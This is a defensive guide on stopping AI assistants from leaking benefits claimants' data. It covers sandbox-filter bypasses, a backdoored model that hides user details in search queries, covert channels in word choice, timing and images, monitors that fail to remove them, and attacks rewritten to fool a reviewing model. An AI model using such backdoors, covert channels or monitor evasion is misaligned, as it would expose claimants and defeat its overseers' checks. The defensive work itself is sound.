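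OpenAI told the researchers that it had already found the underlying problem, and it finished deploying a fix on 20 February 2026. The Hacker News (2026) reported no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw maliciously. The researchers also described an attack that uses a prompt the user copies from a website, perhaps one that promises better results or free premium features. An agency can limit staff to GPTs it has built itself, but a caseworker can still paste in a stranger's prompt.

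### When the filter and the system read an address differently

A filter can also approve one destination while the computer connects to another. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Silently Patches Claude Code Sandbox Bypass* describes such a fault, which researcher Aonan Guan disclosed in May 2026. Claude Code's proxy checked whether a host name ended in a permitted domain, but the operating system ignored everything after a certain special character. If that character came before the permitted ending, the proxy could approve the name and the operating system would connect to the host named before the character.

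Guan's example used a list entry that covered all subdomains of a permitted site. With an entry for one exact host name, the proxy would have refused the altered name, because the whole name has to match. The proxy should also reject any name containing a character that host names can't include. It should make the connection itself, using the address it has checked, because another program may interpret the name differently.

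According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code normally asks the user before a command connects to a new domain. In auto mode, Claude lists the hosts a command needs and a classifier reviews them. Neither check is reliable if the computer can connect to a host other than the one the user or classifier approved.

An earlier fault in the same sandbox was simpler and arguably worse, because the sandbox treated a setting meant to block all outbound traffic as permission for all of it. Anthropic fixed the fault on 26 November 2025. The public vulnerability record named a software library called sandbox-runtime, not Claude Code, and Guan said most users wouldn't know the library existed. Guan's own finding had no vulnerability number when SecurityWeek reported it. Agencies often use these numbers to decide what to update, so they could easily miss both faults.

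| Fault | Reported to the company | Fixed | Made public |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | January 2025 | May 2025 | 11 June 2025 |
| ShadowLeak | June 2025 | By 3 September 2025 | September 2025 |
| AgentCore name lookups | 1 September 2025 | 15 April 2026 | 16 March 2026 |
| ChatGPT name lookups | Date not published | 20 February 2026 | 30 March 2026 |
| Claude Code host names | 3 April 2026 | 31 March 2026, according to Anthropic | May 2026 |

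Anthropic says its own security team found and fixed the host-name fault before Guan reported it. Guan dates the fix to a slightly later version, released in April. Going by Anthropic's date, the fault existed for 162 days after the sandbox became generally available. The AgentCore fix came 226 days after the first report.

An agency can't do much to shorten these periods, but it can avoid depending on a single control. If the agency runs the sandbox inside a network it controls that blocks outside DNS lookups, a fault in the product's filter won't let the code connect to the outside.

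### Search queries from a backdoored model

Prompt injection starts with text from an outsider, but a model can also contain a backdoor, which is harmful behaviour that someone trained it to show only under certain conditions. This risk matters most to an agency that downloads a model to run on its own hardware. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* tests such an attack, called Back-Reveal.

The attacker takes an open model, trains it to treat certain ordinary words as triggers, and publishes it as a specialised assistant. One trigger in the study combined "donepezil", a dementia drug, with "memory care". When a user's question contains a trigger, the model first calls a tool that retrieves stored details about the user. It then encodes those details and sends them in what looks like a search request to the attacker's server, which is disguised as a search or documentation service.

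The researchers trained three models with between 7 and 20 billion parameters, including OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. The attack began in 94.3% to 98.8% of 1,000 questions that contained the trigger, and longer triggers worked more reliably. With triggers of two or more words, no more than 0.3% of ordinary questions set it off. The models' scores on a general quality test fell by less than 1%, so an agency that tested only answer quality would probably not notice anything wrong.

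The attacker's server can also return text that leads the model to ask the user for more information. The researchers tested this text against seven programs that rank search results and two that filter them, NeMo Guardrails and LLM Guard. The table shows how often the text ranked in the top five results and then passed each filter.

| Text returned by the attacker's server | Passed NeMo Guardrails | Passed LLM Guard |
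|---|---|---|
| Relevant information only | 99.2% | 98.8% |
| Information with an open request for personal details | 40.3% | 27.1% |
| Information that only hints at the details wanted | 86.7% | 81.2% |

For example, the returned text might mention that network speeds vary by region and provider, and the backdoored model would then ask where the user lived. Neither filter inspected outgoing requests. Blocking all the returned text would not have protected the details in the original request, because they had already been sent.

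The researchers estimated how much a long conversation would leak but didn't measure it. They estimated that five exchanges with a fully cooperative user would reveal about 7.8 of ten personal details, but their formula gives only 5.2 to 6.5 at the success rates they report. Their estimate falls to 0.8 if the user has only a 25% chance of continuing at each step. An attacker with access to case files wouldn't need to ask the caseworker, because the model could retrieve the details directly.

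*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) warns against treating laboratory demonstrations as evidence that a particular released model is malicious. It also points out that a locally hosted model on an isolated network cannot contact an attacker by itself, whatever its developers trained it to do. The agency should still get models from a source it can verify and test what tool calls they make, because Back-Reveal leaves almost no sign in the answers that users see.

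An allowlist would have blocked the attacker's server. The researchers argue that allowlists are impractical for general-purpose search tools, which need many sources, but the caseworker assistant needs only 15 sites and one search company. That company could still receive encoded data in search queries. A query of 120 characters, each chosen from 64 possibilities, can hold 720 bits, enough for 24 Social Security numbers. The exact-match filter wouldn't recognise an encoded number, though a rule against long random-looking strings probably would.

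With three searches per request, the assistant could send the company a complete 16,000-bit file in eight requests. It could not do this if it searched only the nightly copies of the government sites.

### Covert channels and Lampson's confinement problem

In 1973 Butler Lampson described the confinement problem, which is how to stop a program from passing on the data that its user entrusts to it. A program that can't write to an outside file or send a message can still leak data by varying how heavily it uses the processor, if another program observes the variation. Lampson also treated the bill for using the program as a possible leak, since the program's owner could hide information in the amount.

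A language model can hide data in its choice of words, because there are usually several acceptable ways to write a sentence. If the assistant can write either "help" or "assist", an attacker who has influenced the model can use that choice to send one bit. Thirty such choices, spread across a few letters that each read normally, could convey a Social Security number. Unlike splitting a secret into pieces, this covert channel may leave no recognisable piece for a filter to find.

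*An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (Metere, 2026) proposes software that checks and alters outgoing messages to remove hidden signals. Metere works for Enclawed, which develops the product containing the monitor, and the results below come from Metere's own tests.

The monitor assumes that an attacker already controls what the agent tries to send. It has ten stages for text.

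| Stage | What it does |
|---|---|
| Canonicaliser | Removes invisible characters, replaces look-alike letters and puts data fields in a standard order |
| Taint tracker | Blocks passwords, keys and values already marked as sensitive |
| Entropy scanner | Estimates how much hidden data a message could hold |
| Replay sentinel | Flags repeated messages that differ only cosmetically |
| Noise injector | Standardises repeated spaces and punctuation |
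| Semantic scrambler | Replaces synonyms, contractions and active or passive phrasing with one fixed choice |
| LLM scrambler | Has a language model rephrase the message |
| Timing scrambler | Adds a random delay |
| Behavioural invariants | Limits the rate and volume of messages, and can release them at fixed intervals |
| Cover traffic | Sends filler messages so that real ones are harder to distinguish |

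By default, only the canonicaliser and the taint tracker change or block messages. Most of the other stages just record what they would have done, because standardising the spaces in a formatted table, for example, could make it unreadable. An agency turns these stages on after seeing how they would affect its normal traffic.

### Measuring what still gets through

Metere tested the monitor with 15 encoders, programs that hide secret bits in text, images or sound. A matching decoder then tried to recover the bits from whatever the monitor let through. The measure of success is mutual information, which is how much the recovered bit *Y* reveals about the hidden bit *X*:

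*I*(*X*; *Y*) = Σ *p*(*x*, *y*) log₂ [*p*(*x*, *y*) / (*p*(*x*) *p*(*y*))]

Here *p*(*x*, *y*) is how often a hidden value *x* and a recovered value *y* occur together, and *p*(*x*) and *p*(*y*) are how often each occurs overall. If the hidden bits are random, the result is one bit when the decoder always recovers them and zero when it does no better than a coin toss. A decoder that is right 90% of the time, with errors equally likely in both directions, still gets about 0.53 bits from each hidden bit.

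With all the relevant stages on, this residual capacity fell to zero for 14 of the 15 encoders. The remaining encoder varied the average brightness of a series of images. Making every image equally bright would ruin them, so the monitor rounds each image's average brightness to one of eight levels, which still allows up to three bits per image (log₂ 8).

The default settings did much less. They closed the channels that used invisible characters, look-alike letters or the order of data fields, but did nothing to those that used spaces, punctuation, synonyms or blocks of encoded text. The monitor detected these in every trial without removing them. The spacing channel stayed fully open with the canonicaliser on, which contradicts one of Metere's examples, where the canonicaliser removes hidden spacing.

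A result of zero means that the tested decoder recovered no hidden data, but a better encoder and decoder might succeed. The text tests had only 20 or 40 trials for each channel. The image defence destroys data hidden in the two least significant bits of each colour value, but Metere acknowledges that an attacker could use the next bit instead and recover everything. The caseworker assistant sends only text, so the agency can block images and sound.

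Metere also left the LLM scrambler out of the measurements, because it needs a live model and gives different results each time. Yet this stage should handle the most sophisticated encodings, which use phrasing that no fixed list of synonyms covers. The scrambler sends each message to another model, which needs its own entry in the agency's table of permitted destinations. If that model is unavailable, the message goes out unchanged. Rephrasing could also make a decision letter state the law slightly wrongly, so a caseworker would have to check the letter again.

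Data can also leak through the timing of messages, and closing this channel delays searches. Rounding the sending times left about a fifth of the channel open, while releasing messages at fixed intervals closed it. If the agency released one search every 30 seconds, a caseworker would wait 15 seconds on average, even with nobody else in the queue. The agency would also have to send dummy searches in the unused slots, because gaps would reveal when caseworkers had searches to send.

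### A daily budget for hidden data

The monitor also keeps a capacity budget for each destination. The entropy scanner estimates how much hidden data each message might contain and subtracts that amount from the budget, which refills at a set rate. When the budget runs out, the monitor delays or cancels further suspicious messages.

A Social Security number takes about 30 bits, so if the agency allows 100 bits a day, an attacker can get three numbers out each day. That is serious for the three claimants affected, but getting out the numbers of all 12,000 would take 3,600 days, or nearly ten years. A complete case file of 16,000 bits would take 160 days, though compression could shorten that.

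A budget therefore protects well against bulk theft but very little against the leak of a single sensitive fact. Revealing whether a claimant has HIV takes one bit, so an attacker could get that answer for 100 people a day and for every claimant in 120 days.

Separate budgets also add up. If the search company and the 15 government sites each have a budget of 100 bits a day, 1,600 bits could leave every day. An attacker who could observe all 16 destinations would have a complete file in ten days, so the agency should also set an overall limit.

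The budget counts only what the scanner detects. Metere accepts that an agent can always reveal one bit by sending or not sending a message. Suppose the assistant could make or skip a web lookup in each of its 4,000 daily requests, and an attacker could see which it did. The assistant could then leak up to 4,000 bits a day, enough for a complete file in four days, even if every lookup was ordinary. Using fixed copies of the websites removes this signal because outsiders no longer see any lookups.

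A strict budget will also block legitimate messages. The scanner deliberately overestimates how much data is hidden in a message, so it may count a random reference number as hidden data. At six bits per character, a 12-character reference would use 72 of the day's 100 bits. The software could exempt references found in the case database if it also checks that they belong to the case in the message. Otherwise, an attacker could encode information by choosing which reference number to send.

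For most benefits agencies, removing invisible characters, limiting outgoing messages to fixed formats and closing unnecessary connections are probably worth doing first. The full set of stages makes more sense where a single leaked fact, such as a police informant's name, could get someone killed. Even then, keeping the name out of the assistant's context would be safer. Slow leaks that stay under the budget need to be found through the audit logs.

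### Leaks that need no outside address

Some leaks never cross the boundary that egress filters monitor. On 8 September 2026, Check Point Research disclosed that one ChatGPT user could send hidden commands to another user's session and get the results back. This was possible even though OpenAI ran each account's code in a separate container and containers from different accounts couldn't contact each other.

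All the containers could reach the same internal service. TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages* explains that any container could attach notes to an item there, and any other container could read them. The attacker's container left commands in the notes, and the victim's container left the stolen data. In the demonstration, the data included email from the victim's connected Gmail account, which ChatGPT retrieved while answering an ordinary question from the victim.

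An allowlist wouldn't have helped, because the containers were supposed to reach the internal service. OpenAI has since closed the path. An agency can reduce the risk by paying for an instance that it doesn't share with other customers, but it should ask whether the internal services are separate too.

Data can also reach the wrong person within the agency, without any attacker. Each of the 200 caseworkers is responsible for an average of 60 of the 12,000 files. Suppose the assistant shows a caseworker the new address of their own former partner, whose file is assigned to a colleague. The egress filter would not block the answer, because the screen is a permitted destination and the caseworker is a permitted user. The disclosure may put the former partner in danger.

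Checking permissions before retrieval prevents the AI system from retrieving records that the user isn't allowed to see, but the application may still reuse an answer it prepared for someone else. Many applications store answers to save money. If the application matches stored answers to questions by wording alone, a fraud investigator and a caseworker who both type "summarise the Alvarez case" will get the same summary, and the caseworker may learn which neighbour reported the claimant. Memory shared by a team can cause the same problem.

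The agency could store answers separately for each user, or not store answers about cases at all. The software should also check an answer's labels against the permissions of the person about to see it, including when someone opens an old conversation or forwards a link to it. A caseworker who changes teams may lose the right to read answers they were allowed to see last month.

Statistics can also reveal facts about individuals. Suppose a manager who may see totals but not files asks how many claimants in a town receive a disability supplement, and gets 34. The manager then asks for the total without Mill Lane and gets 33, so exactly one claimant there receives it. Both totals are well above a minimum group size of five, so a rule that checks each answer separately would allow them. To prevent this, the software has to compare related questions or offer only a fixed set of reports.

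If the assistant gave about 4,000 answers a day and one in 1,000 showed a caseworker information they had no right to see, that would be four such answers a day, or about 1,000 in a working year. Most would probably be harmless, and caseworkers might not realise they should report them. The assistant could have a button for reporting an answer about the wrong person. The button would hide the answer and alert the privacy team, so the caseworker would not have to copy the details into an email.

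## Audit logs and anomaly detection

A leak that stays under every limit can still leave a trace in the audit log, which records who used the assistant, what it read and what it sent. Anomaly detection searches that log for activity that differs from normal use, so it can only find what the agency recorded.

### What to record

The caseworker assistant should write one entry for each request and one for each tool call, all with the same request number.

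| Item | Example | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| User and role | Caseworker 118, housing team | Work outside the person's role |
| Purpose | Refusal letter, chosen from a form | Data the task didn't need |
| Record identifiers | One case number, five named fields | Browsing or bulk copying |
| Labels | Confidential, untrusted | An outsider's text in the context before a transfer |
| Tool calls with arguments | Web lookup, housing-rates page | Case details in a search |
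| Destination | Approved government site | Unusual recipients |
| Size | 310 characters sent | Large or growing transfers |
| Filter decision | Allowed under rule 4 | Repeated refusals, which may mean someone is testing the limits |

Log entries also need to record the time, the model version, and the filter rule version, because "rule 4" may refer to a different rule in six months.

The simplest check compares the fields a request fetched with the fields its purpose requires. A refusal letter needs five fields, so a request to draft one is suspicious if it also fetched a bank account number, no matter who made it.

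Labels help reviewers follow data from one session to another. Azarafrooz (2026), in *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents*, describes a secret that enters a system in one session, becomes neutral prose in a weekly digest in another, and later leaves as an attachment to a status update. Without labels, nothing in the last step links the attachment to the secret.

For requests that start on the provider's servers, the agency depends on the records that its contract entitles it to.

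### The log as a second store of sensitive records

An investigator may need any part of a prompt or answer, but saving them all in full can let a thief who reaches the log steal case files without access to the case database. If the assistant attaches a complete case file to each request, 21 working days of full prompts contain 84,000 copies of files, an average of seven for each of the agency's 12,000 files.

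The agency can keep the structured entries and replace each identifier with a keyed hash, as it does for exact data matching. An investigator who suspects that a claimant's Social Security number leaked can then search the logs for its hash. The software must hash each identifier separately, because a hash of a whole search query matches only an identical query. Identifiers the detector misses remain readable.

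Some investigations need the full text. The agency could encrypt it in a separate store, delete it after 30 days, and require two people to approve access. It should also log that access. Analysts who review alarms would normally use only the structured entries, which the agency might keep for a year. *Beyond Heavy Log Curation* (2026), which describes a detector for long-running intrusions, likewise recommends collecting and keeping only the logs that security work needs and restricting who can read them. The drawback of short retention is that an investigator who discovers a slow leak after three months will have full text for only the last 30 days.

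### When a log becomes a federal record

US agencies can't freely choose how long to keep audit logs, because the Federal Records Act limits what they may destroy. In August 2026 the National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* explained how the act applies to prompts, answers and audit trails. This affects many people, as government AI tools had more than 3.4 million users in May, according to an official cited in *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says* (Will, 2026).

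Whether AI prompts and outputs are federal records depends on whether the agency used them in official business, relied on them for a decision, circulated them or built them into its systems. Early research questions that an employee never uses are probably not records. A decision letter drafted by a model is a record if the agency saves and uses it, and the usual retention schedule for such letters applies.

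An audit trail doesn't become a record merely because the AI system keeps it. In one of the guidance's examples, a security department suspects an employee of misusing resources, so it captures the log of that person's AI activity and uses it to investigate. The log is then a federal record and belongs in the investigation file under the agency's filing rules.

The agency may destroy records only under a schedule that the National Archives has approved. Existing schedules cover system access logs that an agency uses in its business, and records that it needs for less than 180 days and not for legal or financial purposes. A benefits agency that searches its log for leaks every day is arguably using the whole log in its business, so it should confirm with its records officer which schedule applies before it turns on automatic deletion. The software must also be able to exempt from deletion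 any entries that an investigator has captured. The guidance covers only the Federal Records Act, and privacy law may require the agency to delete some material sooner.

### Missing entries

On 4 July 2025 Zack Korman of the security company Pistachio noticed that Microsoft 365 Copilot sometimes summarised a file without the audit log recording that it had opened it. Korman could cause this by asking Copilot not to link to the file in its answer. Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* says that a dishonest employee could have used this to read files unnoticed before leaving their job, and that log entries also went missing by accident.

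Microsoft rated the flaw "important" and told Korman that the full fix would be out on 17 August and that it had no plans to disclose the flaw. It assigned no public vulnerability number because customers had nothing to install. Another researcher, Michael Bargury of Zenity, had reported the same flaw a year earlier. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) confirmed the fix and described the gap as missing file details in Copilot's audit events. An agency that checked only whether events were arriving might therefore have missed the gap.

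Even when the log works, it records Copilot's opening of a file as a Copilot interaction rather than as ordinary file access. A rule that counts only ordinary file access will miss everything an employee reads through the assistant.

Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) reported that Microsoft's tool for building agents failed to log four kinds of change by administrators in August and September 2025, although Microsoft had documented them as logged. Someone with editing rights could have removed an agent's login requirement, switched off its conversation log, published the new version and then questioned it anonymously, all without a record. Microsoft fixed the logging by 5 October. The researchers later found that two of the four events were again missing from the log some of the time, and in March 2026 Microsoft said it couldn't reproduce the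 problem.

To test its audit logs, an agency should perform each important action itself, wait a day, and check that the action was logged. It can also compare logs from separate systems every night. If the case database shows 4,150 file reads by the assistant and the application's log shows 4,090, somebody has to find out why the application's log is missing 60 reads.

### Why most alarms are false

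Suppose the log is complete and a detector examines each of the 4,000 daily requests. One request every ten days is an attack, or one in 40,000. The detector catches 90% of attacks and flags 1% of harmless requests.

It raises 40 false alarms a day and 0.09 real ones. If π is the share of requests that are attacks, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false positive rate, the share of alarms that are real is

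π*d* / (π*d* + (1 − π)*f*)

Only about 0.2% of alarms would be real, so an analyst would work through about 440 false alarms for each real one. Reviewing the day's 40 alarms at 15 minutes each would take ten hours.

| False positive rate | False alarms a day | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 40 | 0.2% |
| 0.1% | 4 | 2% |
| 0.01% | 0.4 | 18% |
| 0.002% | 0.09 | 50% |

Raising the detection rate from 90% to 100% would hardly change these shares. For half of the alarms to be real, the false positive rate has to be near 0.002%. To be 95% confident that the rate is that low, the agency would need about 133,000 harmless requests, or 33 days of traffic, without a false alarm.

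The agency can reduce false alarms by judging each caseworker's day as a whole. That leaves 200 decisions a day, so a 1% false positive rate produces two false alarms a day, and about 4% of alarms are real. The agency can also pass alarms to a separate check. If that check dismisses 90% of the false alarms and keeps 90% of the real ones, the analyst reads four alarms a day instead of 40, but the system catches only 81% of attacks. This assumes that the two stages make unrelated errors, which is optimistic if both react to large volumes.

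### Fixed rules and baselines

A fixed rule flags a condition specified in advance, such as a request for IRS data by a caseworker whose cases involve none. Rules are easy to explain to an employee or a court, but they miss whatever nobody anticipated. *From Noise to Signal* (2026) compares a rule-based tool (Wazuh), a statistical one (OpenSearch) and language models on 75 scenarios, 51 anomalous and 24 normal.

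| Detector | Anomalies found, out of 51 | False alarms, out of 24 |
|---|---|---|
| Wazuh | 16 | 1 |
| OpenSearch | 13 | 0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 35 | 1 |
| Meta's Llama | 45 | 2 |

Llama has the best balance in this test, but its two false alarms in 24 normal scenarios are a rate of 8.3%, or about 330 false alarms a day for the caseworker assistant. With so few scenarios, the true rate for OpenSearch could also be as high as 12%. The test therefore helps compare how much the tools miss, but it is nearly useless for predicting an analyst's workload.

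Anomaly detection compares activity with a baseline, a record of what is normal for a person or role. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) suggests recording the tools each user and role typically uses, the order of calls, the volume of data and the time of access. Software then calculates a z-score, (*x* − μ) / σ, where *x* is today's value, μ is the average and σ is the standard deviation. If a caseworker opens an average of 20 files a day, with a standard deviation of 5, a day with 35 files has a z-score of 3.

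Normal activity varies widely by role. In *LEGION* (2026), a benchmark with invented employees, use of remote connections ranges from 3% to 40% across roles. Its compliance analysts legitimately open files in bulk, which can look like exfiltration. Staff who audit old decisions at a benefits agency would look much the same, and a single baseline for all employees would flag them every week.

Baselines for data volume also need to account for the time of day. In tests with simulated cloud logs, *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) compares two baselines for each hour's volume, one drawn from the same hour on other days and the other from all hours. Nightly backups carried about 30 times the daytime traffic. With the all-hours baseline, they set off false alarms and made the normal range so wide that it hid real spikes. The researchers wrote these baselines after seeing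 which attacks their system had missed, so the results show that the change fixed those misses but not how well the system would detect other attacks.

The method also covers users with little history, such as new caseworkers, who would otherwise have no baseline for weeks. If a user has fewer than five earlier readings for a given hour, the software falls back on that user's other hours, then the user's activity on other tables, and finally other users' activity.

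### Adding up small excesses

If the agency sets its alarm at more than 35 files a day, an insider who opens an average of ten extra files a day, for a daily average of 30, can avoid triggering it on any day by taking fewer extra files on busy days.

A cumulative sum adds up the excess instead. Each day the software calculates

*S* = max(0, *S* + *x* − 20 − 5)

where *x* is the number of files opened, 20 is the average and 5 is an allowance for ordinary variation. The maximum keeps *S* from going below zero, so an insider can't build up credit during a quiet month. If the insider brings the total to 30 every day, *S* rises by 5 a day and reaches the alarm level of 25 on the fifth day, after about 50 extra files.

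This assumes the average is correct and stable, the days are independent, and the insider keeps a steady pace. If the caseworker's legitimate work is still roughly normally distributed around 20, with a standard deviation of 5, the average delay is closer to six days.

An insider who took exactly ten extra files every day, however busy, would exceed the daily threshold of 35 about one day in six, so the threshold would catch them about as quickly as the cumulative sum would. But with 200 honest caseworkers, the threshold would raise a false alarm about every four working days, while the cumulative sum would raise one roughly every two years.

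*SafeDream* (2026) credits the method to a 1954 paper by E. S. Page and notes a 1986 proof that it gives the shortest possible detection delay for a given rate of false alarms. The proof applies when the statistician knows what the data looks like before and after the change. An agency won't know this about an insider. *SafeDream* applies the formula to risk scores for the turns of a conversation, and an agency could similarly add up a detector's scores for a caseworker's requests.

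Two extra files a day would be well within the allowance, and an insider could probably take 500 a year without setting off the alarm. Counting something more specific would help, such as the files a caseworker opens outside their own 60 or so. If the average is one a day with a standard deviation of one, a rule with an allowance of 1 and an alarm at 5 would catch two extra files a day after about five days, or about ten extra files. Counts that small don't follow a normal distribution closely, so false alarms would be more frequent than in the first example.

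Repeated checks also increase the chance of a false alarm. An honest caseworker has only about a 0.13% chance of exceeding 35 files on a given day, but a 29% chance of doing so at least once in 250 working days. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) shows the same effect in detecting the theft of a model's parameters through its answers. A fixed alarm checked after every response eventually misfired on nearly all of the 1,000 harmless streams of 250 responses. A sequential test, designed to limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm, misfired on none.

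### Looking for suspicious sequences of tool calls

An attack that takes one file and puts its contents into one web search won't show up in file counts. To detect it, software can examine which tools an assistant called, in what order and with what arguments. *TraceAegis* (2025) describes a detector that needs only the inputs, outputs and order of tool calls. An agency can collect these at its proxy without seeing a rented model's internal reasoning.

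In *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, Zavrak (2026) tested how much of this information a detector needs. The main dataset had 605 normal sessions and 3,797 in which an attacker had changed what the agent sent to a tool, what the tool returned, or both. Some detectors received only the tool names, the length of each response, and a code calculated from the arguments. Others received numerical representations of the text.

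Zavrak measured performance mainly by AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen attack a higher score than a randomly chosen normal session. Guessing gives 0.5. The score was 0.64 without the text. With the text, the best neural network reached 0.917, and XGBoost, an older and simpler method based on decision trees, reached 0.975. XGBoost caught 92.7% of attacks with a false positive rate of 7.1%. At that rate, it would raise about 280 false alarms a day if each of the assistant's requests counted as a session.

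The detectors did much worse on a second dataset, which had shorter sessions and subtler attacks. The detector with the best AUROC there caught 61% of attacks and wrongly flagged 21% of normal sessions. In the main dataset, a neural network found 87% of attacks that changed both inputs and outputs, but only 37% of those that changed inputs alone. A hostile letter that changed one argument in an otherwise normal search could look much like these input-only attacks.

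Zavrak also found a flaw that may affect other published results. When the same tasks appeared in both the training and the test data, the detector without text scored 0.898 instead of 0.64, because it had learned which tools belonged to which task. An agency buying a detector should ask whether the vendor tested it on tasks absent from its training data. Even the stricter results may be too high. All the attacks in the main dataset involved one language model, while the normal sessions came from eight, so a detector could have learned that model's writing style.

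The detector needs text, but the log should not contain it. A reasonable compromise is to run the detector at the proxy, where the text is already available, and store only its score with the structured entry. Zavrak's detector works on completed sessions, so the proxy would have to hold the text until each session ended.

### Attacks spread over several sessions

An attacker can split a theft into steps that each look harmless, such as listing files on Monday, summarising one on Wednesday and sending a report on Friday. Azarafrooz, of Intrinsec AI, built a benchmark with 26 such attacks and 28 harmless scenarios, half of which were designed to resemble attacks.

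Claude Sonnet 4.6 reviewed the sessions one at a time, read all the messages in order, or read only the 50 messages that a program ranked as most surprising. Another model then rewrote the suspicious sessions to look like authorised work, such as a scheduled test, without changing the web addresses or file names.

| What the reviewer received | Original attacks found | Rewritten attacks found | False alarms on confusing cases |
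|---|---|---|---|
| One session at a time | 26 of 26 | 14 of 26 | 9 of 14 |
| All messages | 23 of 26 | 13 of 26 | 7 of 14 |
| 50 selected messages | 25 of 26 | 19 of 26 | 3 of 14 |

More context didn't help by itself, even though all the messages fitted easily into the model's context. The many harmless messages seem to have made it harder for the model to detect the few that mattered. Selecting messages worked best, though it still missed seven rewritten attacks. Azarafrooz describes the test as too small to rank particular models, and it used only one company's models.

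The rewritten attacks are the most worrying for a benefits agency, because an insider knows what normal work looks like and can choose "appeal summary" as the purpose of every request. The software should therefore compare the stated purpose with facts the insider can't easily change, such as whether the claimant has an open appeal.

Combining evidence from different logs also helps detect employees who misuse their access. *A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework* (2026) reports results on 76,622 user-days (one employee's activity on one day), of which 966 were malicious. Connecting related events reduced false alarms from about 80 a day with simple thresholds to about six, with an F1 score of 0.675 for identifying the right people. Another setting raised only 0.42 false alarms a day but detected almost nothing, with an F1 score of 0.031.

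The data came from the CERT Insider Threat Dataset. Its publishers at Carnegie Mellon University generated it artificially, although the paper calls it real enterprise data. *OrgForge-IT* (2026) notes that the dataset has no records from login systems and no examples of people deceiving colleagues. Malicious activity is also far more common in the dataset, at about 1.3% of user-days, than it would be at the benefits agency, where one attack every ten days would make it about 0.05%.

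Accuracy figures can be especially misleading on such data. The survey *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (2025) reports 96.1% accuracy for Audit-LLM, a detector made of several language-model agents, on one version of the CERT dataset. On the 76,622 user-days above, a program that never raised an alarm would be 98.7% accurate.

### Language models as reviewers

A language model can read the log entries around an alarm and explain what probably happened, which a z-score can't do. *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (Anand, Kantchelian et al., 2026) tested five models on operating-system logs from 51 scenarios. The models did best at finding exfiltration. Given a condensed version of the logs, GPT-5 found all seven thefts with three false positives in about 76,000 log lines. Gemini 2.5 Pro also found all seven, but with 37 false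 positives.

Deciding whether an alarm was real was harder. On the larger public dataset, Gemini 2.5 Pro labelled 116 of 145 harmless log extracts malicious, and GPT-5 labelled 12 malicious. The models' explanations suggest that they flagged extracts for unusual names and large volumes. Those are poor signs of wrongdoing in a benefits agency, where staff legitimately process hundreds of files after a rate change.

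All five models date from 2025, and current ones would probably do better. Two other findings may still apply to newer models. Smaller models sometimes matched or beat larger ones, and a change to the instructions could help one model and harm another. An agency should therefore test the exact model and instructions it plans to use. A small model might perform well enough, and running it on the agency's own hardware would avoid sending the log to another outside service.

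The reviewing model also reads text that an attacker may have written. Azarafrooz warns that individually harmless messages can combine into a prompt injection when a reviewer receives them together. Anand and colleagues didn't test attacks designed to deceive the models. The reviewing model should have no tools and shouldn't be able to close an alarm permanently. It can rank the alarms, with a person reading the top ones and a random sample of the rest.

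### Canary records

A canary record avoids most of the base-rate problem because nobody has a legitimate reason to use it. The benefits agency could add records for 60 invented claimants to those of its 12,000 real ones. An employee who opened 490 files at random, as many as in the Herefordshire case, would have a 92% chance of opening at least one canary record. An insider looking for a particular neighbour would almost certainly not open any of them.

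Canary files are invented, but they must look real, with plausible notes and dates. The agency has to exclude them from payments and statistics, and keep the list of them from caseworkers. A legitimate search by surname may return a canary, so the alarm should go off only when someone opens the file. Canaries work poorly among a caseworker's own 60 files, because the caseworker knows the real claimants and may open a strange file out of curiosity.

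Raz and colleagues developed steganographic canaries, which remain detectable after someone copies their text elsewhere. Each canary contains a hidden 128-bit identifier, and a filter checks for it before the text reaches a language model. Software can mark an existing document with unusual spaces, invisible characters and look-alike letters. It can also have a small language model generate a false document whose word choices encode the identifier, then add invisible characters and look-alike letters.

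The researchers tested each kind on 100 texts.

| Change to the text | Identifier recovered from marked documents | Identifier recovered from generated documents |
|---|---|---|
| Copying, new line breaks and quotation marks | 100% | 99% |
| Ordinary clean-up by software | 100% | 99% |
| Deliberate removal of hidden marks | 0% | 97% |
| Rewriting by a language model | 0% | 0% |

None of the 800 attempts to decode unmarked text produced a false match. This result is more convincing than finding no errors in most small tests, because a random 128-bit code is extremely unlikely to match a registered one.

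They also ran simulated ransomware that used a language model to choose and analyse files. They ran it once with each kind of canary. Some canaries had tempting names, such as one suggesting a cryptocurrency password. A proxy blocked the ransomware at the first request containing a canary, before it had encrypted anything.

The method needs either a cooperating AI provider or a proxy that the agency controls. At the benefits agency, a web gateway that decrypts traffic could detect a marked document when an employee pastes it into a public chatbot. It would miss the caseworker assistant's summary of that document, because the summary rewrites the text. If the agency also removes invisible characters from outgoing messages to close covert channels, it must check for the identifier before removing them.

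Fake credentials can serve a similar purpose inside a model's context. *Caught in the Act(ivation)* (2026) combines them with a running score of apparent leakage over a conversation and a check on the model's internal activity before it answers. An agency could make the internal check only on a model it runs itself. The method also doesn't cover credentials that leave through tool-call arguments, so the assistant's web searches would need a separate check.

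### Changing workloads and patient attackers

A baseline goes out of date when the work changes. Suppose benefit rates rise in April and caseworkers open 28 files a day instead of 20. The cumulative sum then grows by 3 a day, and nearly all 200 caseworkers set off alarms within about two weeks. *Beyond Heavy Log Curation* advises recalibrating thresholds after changes to workloads, logging or software.

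The agency could compare the number of files each caseworker's assistant reads with the team's median for that day, so that the baseline rises for everyone in a busy month. But if a hostile document in a shared folder made every assistant read extra files, the median would rise and hide the attack. The agency should therefore also monitor the total number of files read across all its assistants.

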